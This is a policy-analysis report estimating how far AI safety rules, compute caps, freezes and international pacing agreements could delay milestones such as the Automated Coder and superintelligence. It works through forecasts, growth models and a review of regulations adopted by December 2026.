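# The Effect of AI Safety Regulation and International Agreements on the Timing of Transformative AI

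## What would it mean for a policy to delay transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments and companies have adopted rules meant to make its development safer, and some people who build AI want measures that would also slow it down. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies (the ones building the most capable systems) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable systems, or even pausing it. In response to the letter, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*.

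Whether any such measure changes the date of transformative AI, and by how much, depends on what counts as arrival.

### The milestones

The comparison with the industrial revolution is a common one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the industrial revolution within a decade. But a change of that size has no single date, so forecasters date narrower events. The AI Futures Project, which grew known for that scenario, works with these:

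- An Automated Coder is AI good enough at software that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar test for research. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

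Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, is a later milestone than these. Forecasters call the period between the automation of AI research and much more capable AI "takeoff", because progress may speed itself up during it. The tests for the coder and the researcher depend on a choice that no company is likely to face in that form, so people will probably argue about whether a milestone has been reached even after it has.

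People also use the terms "superintelligence" and "timelines" loosely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts a superhuman AI researcher as already a form of superintelligence. He lists several other things people mean by "timelines", such as the time until AI has some effect in the physical world or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Any estimate of a delay should specify the milestone being delayed, because one rule can move different milestones by different amounts. The AI Futures Project compared two ways of pacing American companies. One fixes the share of their computing power that may go to improving AI. The other lets them use only older models to help with AI research. Under the second rule, progress would be faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones than under the first. The starting date also matters. A rule that begins early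 mostly lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder milestone, and lengthens takeoff less. A rule could therefore delay the Automated Coder by a year but superintelligence by a very different amount. The milestone in the group's own international plan is superintelligence, which the plan would delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

### A difference between two dates

The delay that a policy causes is the date the milestone arrives with the policy minus the date it would have arrived without it. Nobody can observe the second date. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 under a strict American law, for example, nobody can observe when it would have arrived if Congress had voted the law down. Every figure for a delay therefore comes from a model, an analogy or somebody's judgment.

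Published forecasts change too much to serve as the date transformative AI would have arrived without a policy. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (the date by which he thought it 50% likely) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. If an Automated Coder arrived six months later than such a forecast, that would be very weak evidence that a law had delayed it.

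In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether it was predicting the actual date of transformative AI or the date if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its published materials implied the actual date, while some of its forecasters assumed full-speed development. It has since settled on full speed, which is a clearer baseline but still not quite the one a lawmaker needs. Measuring the effect of one law requires a comparison with a world that keeps all its other laws and frictions, whereas a full-speed forecast leaves out all deliberate slowing.

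A better method is to run one model twice with the same assumptions, once with the policy and once without. Much of the uncertainty about the date affects both runs and cancels when one date is subtracted from the other, but error about how strongly progress responds to whatever the policy restricts remains. In 2026, the AI Futures Project rebuilt part of its model to simulate the training of the leading system explicitly, so the project can estimate the effect of cutting the computing power available for development.

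This report counts a delay of six months or more as material. That threshold is a convention, and a shorter delay could matter a good deal if takeoff lasted only a year or so. The amount of progress made in six months also changes over time. METR, an outside evaluator with deep access to Anthropic, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's systems have been improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. At that pace, a six-month delay would hold back roughly as much progress as a year used to bring.

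### Current forecasts

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder, which all assume full technical speed. For each stated probability, the column gives the date by which the forecaster thought the Automated Coder was that likely to have arrived.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
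| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided, that this gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. These inputs are Kokotajlo's medians, and the first is uncertain. He treated 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound on the present speedup, while staff at Anthropic had put theirs at 4.

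These forecasts were revised in less than three months. METR's assessment appeared on 5 November, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even in the most aggressive of their August distributions, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which makes the August medians of 2029 and 2030 for the Automated Coder look late. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

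The estimates in METR's report are uncertain and hard for the public to check. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is based largely on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Several people who read the report closely ended up with slower forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. His main objection is that the report covers only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research,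 which could be slow to collect, and METR's evidence has no bearing on that step.

Experts surveyed have also tended to predict slower progress, but their record is poor. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A year later, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated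 it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with proven records of prediction) underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

The forecasters who expect faster progress deserve some deference because of their record on capabilities. That record doesn't settle Tadepalli's objection, since nobody has yet seen an automated research effort try to master everything else. A baseline of 2027 or 2028 seems reasonable for the Automated Coder, but the range for top-expert-dominating AI is much wider.

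### Built, released, adopted

All of those forecasts are about when a system will first exist. Policy can also change when a company releases it and how quickly the economy adopts it, and can affect each of the three by a different amount.

Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If a law had required three months of government review before release, the public would have waited longer, but the company could still have used the model from February to help build the next one. Delaying a release might even free computing power for research, since customers would not be using it, though the company would also lose revenue that pays for more chips. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under that rule, the public would probably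 get each model before the company could use it for research.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so strictly it arrives only with adoption, and a policy could delay it by slowing adoption alone. For example, licensing rules could keep AI out of hospitals and courts without slowing frontier development. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Those who expect superintelligence soon generally expect the transformation to follow very quickly, which Williams doubts. If adoption is the slow step, a six-month delay in the laboratory might have little effect on when the economy changes.

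### What progress runs on

To slow the building of a system, a policy has to limit something that developers need. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the roles of training compute (the chips and electricity used to produce a model) and algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same capability from less compute). A method that doubles the yield of each chip has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so Cotra multiplies training compute by algorithmic progress to measure overall capability. Finding better methods takes research labour and additional compute to test ideas by experiment.

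Until recently people supplied nearly all of the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace, because labour is only one of several inputs. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible and suspects that much of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments, which a company would buy as its researchers became more productive. He cites a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times, but that figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

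A rule about which models may do research would slow companies a great deal if AI labour is now the main driver of progress, but much less if Tadepalli is right. In that case, limits on compute would slow them more.

### Three kinds of policy

The AI Futures Project classifies pacing proposals by whether they target compute, measured capability, the use of AI in research, human researchers, or the public release of models. Broader categories are enough for questions about timing.

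Rules on conduct govern how a company develops and sells AI without limiting how fast it may do so. For example, they may require the company to test its models, publish a safety plan, report accidents and guard against theft.

Some policies limit the resources used to develop AI. A compute cap limits how much compute a developer can use in one training run or hold in total. A compute floor limits development indirectly by reserving compute for other uses. In one version, proposed by the AI Futures Project, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The nine-month rule also limits an input, because it rations AI research labour.

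Some policies directly limit how fast AI capabilities improve. A pause is the bluntest policy of this kind. A government could also regularly measure the capabilities of the best models and tighten or loosen other restrictions to keep progress at a chosen pace.

These categories overlap. Raising the floor for customer service from 70% to 100% would turn it into a pause on frontier training. A requirement that companies keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a month is a rule on conduct for a company that can make a convincing safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below the limit). But it sets the pace of development for a company that can't, because that company has to hold back its next system until it can. Ordinary conduct rules can also cause delay when they pull researchers or compute away from development or require a wait before anyone may use a finished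 model.

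## How does a rule turn into lost time?

A rule can slow AI development by diverting chips, staff or money that would otherwise go into making AI more capable, or by making developers wait. A six-week wait can delay a project by six weeks if it falls on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines the earliest date the project can finish. Extra work may cause no delay if it can be done alongside those steps.

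### Waits

Suppose a law requires six weeks of safety tests on every new model. A company could test near-final versions before training finished, while other teams prepared the next model. The tests would use staff time and chips but would hardly delay either model.

The law might also bar the company from using the new model internally until the tests are over. Its researchers would then carry on with the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, in six weeks they do work that would have taken five weeks with it, so the company loses one week. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the company loses three weeks. It loses all six only if research has to stop completely. The loss recurs with each model, so a company that trained four models on the way to transformative AI would lose between 4 and 24 weeks in these examples.

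Adding staff may not make up for the weeks lost to a mandatory wait. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If he is right, such a wait would delay even a company with almost unlimited AI labour.

### A law of progress

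The cost of a tax depends on how strongly progress responds to the thing taxed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers an explicit formula for compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The same formula appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of an agreement between rivals:

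$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{0.5}$$

- *F* is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The dot over it means its rate of increase per month.
- *K* is the company's total compute.
- *x* is the share of that compute spent on capability research, so *xK* is the amount capability research gets.
- *φ(F)* is the productivity of research when the best model has capability *F*. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold between the two milestones, because better models do better research.

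The exponent of 0.5 means that returns diminish: four times the research compute only doubles the speed.

In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. These numbers are illustrative. The doubling time matches the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending, which Gan treats as a fast case. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the exponent.

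To turn a cut in research compute into a delay, note that compute quadruples every year, so its square root doubles every year. The research effort a company has accumulated by month *t* is then proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At full speed this reaches 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83, when takeoff ends at month 18. A company with a smaller research share makes only a fraction *m* of the full-speed progress from the same total compute and the same models, where *m* is the square root of *x*/0.5. It has to accumulate the same 1.83, so it finishes at month

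$$t = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{m}\right)$$

The productivity term *φ* cancels because both companies climb through the same levels of capability.

| Cut in research compute | Research share | *m* | Length of takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 18.0 months | none |
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.995 | 18.1 months | 1.7 days |
| 10% | 45% | 0.949 | 18.6 months | 18 days |
| 50% | 25% | 0.707 | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
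| 90% | 5% | 0.316 | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |

The 90% cut corresponds to the AI Futures Project's proposed compute floors, which would leave 5% of a company's compute for capability research. A rule would have to take about 63% of research compute to cause a six-month delay. A testing or reporting requirement that uses 1% is far below that level.

The exponent is the weakest part of this calculation because Gan did not estimate it from data. If takeoff at full speed still lasts 18 months, an exponent of 0.3 gives a delay of 13 days for the 10% cut and 11 months for the 90% cut. An exponent of 1 gives delays of 24 days and 19 months. The AI Futures Model, on which the Automated Coder forecasts are based, assumes that ten times the compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.4. Under any of these values, small cuts cause delays of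 days or weeks, while the delay from the large cut is uncertain by a factor of almost two.

The delay also depends on which use of compute the rule cuts. In Gan's model, the company can raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its compute without delaying any milestone, as long as the extra compute would otherwise have served customers. Capability research then loses no compute. Gan assumes that the company's total compute grows at the same rate under any rule, but a real company with less compute to sell might buy fewer chips.

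That growth in compute is also why a 90% cut doesn't cause a longer delay. If compute stayed constant and takeoff at full speed still took 18 months, the cut would lengthen takeoff to 57 months. When compute grows, the slowed company reaches each level later but has more chips by then.

The same thing happens with waits. In Gan's calibration, a company that starts takeoff a year late has four times as much compute by then, so it could match full-speed progress with 12.5% of its compute. If it went back to using 50%, it would make up much of the lost year. This buildup is known as a compute overhang, and the AI Futures Project likens it to "dry tinder". By the formula, a year-long halt at the Automated Coder delays top-expert-dominating AI by 5.2 months, while a year-long halt just before that point delays it by the full 12.

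### Freezing compute before takeoff

A government could also stop the growth of compute well before AI automates research. Estimates of the resulting delay usually treat capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, as Cotra does. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Capability then grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 450,000-fold over five years. If a freeze on compute leaves only the improvement in algorithms, the same gain takes 11.8 years instead of five.

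More recent growth rates change the result a good deal. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, five years of progress at the combined rate would take 12.3 years with training compute held constant. But threefold may be too low for algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

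| Algorithmic progress per year | Five years become | One year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 12.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 8.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | 7.1 years | 1.4 years |

The last column is closer to the present situation if the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028. At Ho's best guess, an immediate freeze would add about eight months to a one-year wait. At fiftyfold, it would add about five months, which is less than a material delay.

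At the fast end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. This range probably overstates the rate relevant to a freeze, which is meant to delay new capabilities. Matching a known capability may be easier than reaching a new one, for example because a developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model.

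How much compute growth a freeze would prevent is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, but not forever. If growth in training compute would have slowed to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a freeze prevents less. With tenfold algorithmic progress a year, advances that would have taken five years without a freeze would then take seven with one.

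All these rates describe the past, but the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) bases this comparison on figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models.

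If better algorithms caused that, the table's middle rows are out of date and a freeze would delay progress less. But gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its spare compute to use. A freeze would have prevented that scale-up, so if gw is right, it would delay progress more. Under either explanation, the loss figures can't show the overall rate of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

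### Do algorithms advance without more compute?

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after a freeze. That is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test which ideas work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first study to measure how much compute it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Some of these nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers could check them without training a whole model, although the checks sometimes needed many chips.

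Barnett then asked whether researchers could have developed each innovation under either of two very strict caps. One limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The other limited hardware to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the largest known AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

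Innovations are requiring more computing power, though. Among those that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware requirements grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025. A freeze at the current frontier would leave researchers with far more than 1,000 H100s.

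The study has gaps that bias it in both directions. It counts the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts, much of the later work of checking that an idea still holds up at large scale, and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would be more careful with compute and might look for different ideas that needed less of it.

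A more serious problem is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much important innovations contribute by removing them from small models one at a time. They could account for less than a tenfold gain, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from a few innovations that become more valuable as compute grows.

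The clearest case is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments Epoch AI describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, but that is far beyond the range of the data.

The Transformer also took little compute to develop. By Barnett's figures, its inventors used hardware with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A strict cap would have let them invent it but would have kept anyone from getting most of the benefit. So a cap could slow progress a great deal even if, as Barnett found, many ideas take little compute to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress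 will fail if they don't also limit compute.

How much this lengthens the delay from a freeze depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from growing compute. If half of it does, measured on a logarithmic scale, a freeze would cut a tenfold yearly improvement to about 3.2-fold. Five years of progress would then take 17 years, instead of the 8.5 it would take if algorithmic progress didn't slow. Half is a guess, and there is evidence for a lower share. Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

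In the AI Futures Model, research slows when compute for experiments stops growing, so a freeze on compute can cause long delays. With settings that put the Automated Coder in 2030, a freeze at the start of 2027 postpones it to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 postpones it only to March 2031, because the missing compute takes years to slow research and the Automated Coder is close by then. But the later freeze still roughly triples the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, from 1.3 years to about 4.

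Those settings are out of date because Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is now November 2027. A freeze today would come about as close to that milestone as the 2029 freeze does in the model, so the delay of about one year is a better guide than the nine-year delay.

### Takeoff on a tenth of the compute

A freeze leaves companies with the chips they already have, but a rule could instead take most of those chips away from AI development at the start of takeoff. In a version of the AI Futures Model, takeoff is about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) at a company that loses 90% of its development compute than at one that keeps it all, assuming neither gets more afterwards. The cut applies equally to experiments, running automated researchers, and training.

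The slowdown is larger than Gan's formula would suggest because the cut does damage twice. It slows the search for better algorithms, and it also leaves less compute for training models with the algorithms already found. The company can make up for the lost training compute only by finding still better algorithms, which get harder to find as it goes. The slowdown *N* is approximately

$$N = \left(r \cdot 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

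*r* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements become harder. If they never become harder, *β* is zero and the slowdown is just *r*. If they become harder very quickly, algorithms can't compensate and the slowdown approaches the full tenfold. A *β* of 1 means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms halves the rate at which the same effort improves them further. With that *β*, and with *r* equal to the square root of 10 (about 3.2) as in Gan's formula, the slowdown is about 5.6.

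The largest source of uncertainty in this figure is the current rate of algorithmic progress. The figure also relies on a poll of AI researchers to estimate how research responds to compute. A company could reduce the slowdown by protecting its most valuable uses of compute instead of cutting everything equally. But the model treats all training as one continuous run that never restarts. If a new design required training from scratch, a company with a tenth of the compute would lose more time than the model predicts.

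If compute stayed fixed, a sixfold slowdown would stretch an 18-month takeoff to 108 months, compared with 57 months under Gan's formula. If companies could keep doubling their compute every six months after the cut, Gan's estimate would fall to 33 months, and the 108-month estimate would also fall.

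## Have the safety rules adopted so far slowed frontier AI?

The safety rules adopted so far have probably slowed frontier AI by no more than days or weeks. As of December 2026, none of the main rules takes compute away from frontier developers or requires them to get permission before training a model. Most require companies to test their models, explain how they manage risk and report accidents. A few can delay a release, but a company can keep developing AI while it waits.

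### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over frontier developers than any American law does. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

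The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

So far the Commission seems mostly to have asked questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced,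 if necessary with fines and removal from the market.

The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission can't stop anyone from training one. The closest thing to a limit on training is in the EU's code of practice, which most leading developers (though not Meta) have signed to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company judges this for its own models. The open letter includes the complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

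California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers have to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not review models before companies train or release them.

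New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law doesn't include that ban.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes both state laws, and a third in Illinois, as transparency legislation. He now wants the US government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Even that power would not restrict training, unlike the bills that would limit the pace of development directly.

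Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. The rules exempt research and internal use. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the required tests as stronger than anything American law requires, but roughly on par with what leading American companies already do. Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to label AI-generated content. They can add labels to a finished product, so this rule has almost no effect on when they train models.

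Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the six companies agreed to form safety monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could become something like an embedded evaluator, with continuing access inside the company, but the published deadlines don't require it. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,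 Safety Promises*.

A separate American scheme, also voluntary, lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). A company that waited the full 30 days would delay public access to its model by a month, but its own researchers could still use it during that time.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop or delay training? | Can it stop or delay release? |
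|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No, apart from a voluntary promise in the code of practice | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | Only while the company finishes its report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | No | Only while the company finishes its paperwork |
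| China's registration and labelling rules | In force since 2023 and 2025 | No | Yes, for services open to the public |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No | No |

### What compliance costs

The rules could still slow development by using up money and attention. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do this kind of safety testing, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the training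 cost.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had already argued that testing was too cheap, relative to training, to slow innovation. But when Alexander asked people at AI companies about his figure, they told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay rather than the direct cost. They suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as third-party audits and chips that report their location.

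Alexander also gives a way to convert these monetary costs into time. He treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a company that loses 2% of its compute falls behind by three to six days. He considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10% loss would put the company 17 to 33 days behind. To delay a company by six months, the rules would have to use up 44% to 68% of its compute.

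His estimate of the training cost could be too high. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, the same tests would add 1% to the cost, and friction might bring the total increase to 10%. That would still mean a delay of weeks.

The essayist Rohit Krishnan objected to Alexander's whole approach in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. Alexander's calculation works only if a company can keep its safety evaluators separate from everyone else, and Krishnan thinks no organisation works like that. He says other staff have to coordinate with the evaluators, which slows the rest of the company. At Facebook, for example, he puts the legal department at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, and thinks it slows the business by far more than that 2.5% share would suggest. He also worries that compliance work will deter the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire.

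Alexander replied in the comments that his 1% already included this friction, because people inside the companies had told him to multiply the direct cost by ten, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan answered on Strange Loop Canon that he accepted 1 to 2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost. But he thinks friction limits how fast an organisation can move, so its effect could be much larger than its cost.

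Krishnan is right that a small cost can cause a large delay, as when everyone has to wait for one official's signature. But only a large slowdown would cause a material delay. Legal staff make up 2.5% of Facebook's workforce, and a company that worked 2.5% more slowly throughout an 18-month takeoff would finish about two weeks late. To finish six months late, it would have to work 25% more slowly. Krishnan has no measurement of how much faster Facebook would be without its lawyers. They also handle contracts, lawsuits and privacy, so their share of the staff is a poor guide to the burden of publishing a safety framework.

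Alexander's evidence is thin too. He doesn't report how many people he asked, and they were guessing about laws that had not yet taken effect. But his estimate is at least about the right laws. One reader of the exchange pointed out that leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, including external testing before release. If so, most of the 1% can't be attributed to the laws, since the companies would have done the work anyway. Another reader thought researchers were generally happy to do the compliance work, because it currently consists mostly of evaluating language models.

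Krishnan's argument works better as a warning about future rules than about those adopted so far. He points to finance after 2008 and aviation after 9/11, where regulation began with sensible precautions and kept growing. A rule that made research teams wait for approval at many points would slow them much more than its monetary cost would suggest. He accepts that most of the rules under discussion don't yet seem to have made the United States "the Brussels of AI".

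### Progress since the rules began

Frontier AI progress has sped up while governments have been introducing safety rules. The sharpest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a possible basis for shared safety limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, measuring loss as log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, the month after SB 53 came into force, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

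The earlier line is so flat that the contrast may be misleading. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separated them, and that the large gains began with GPT-5.3. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

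OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those three flat years because other parts of training got better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

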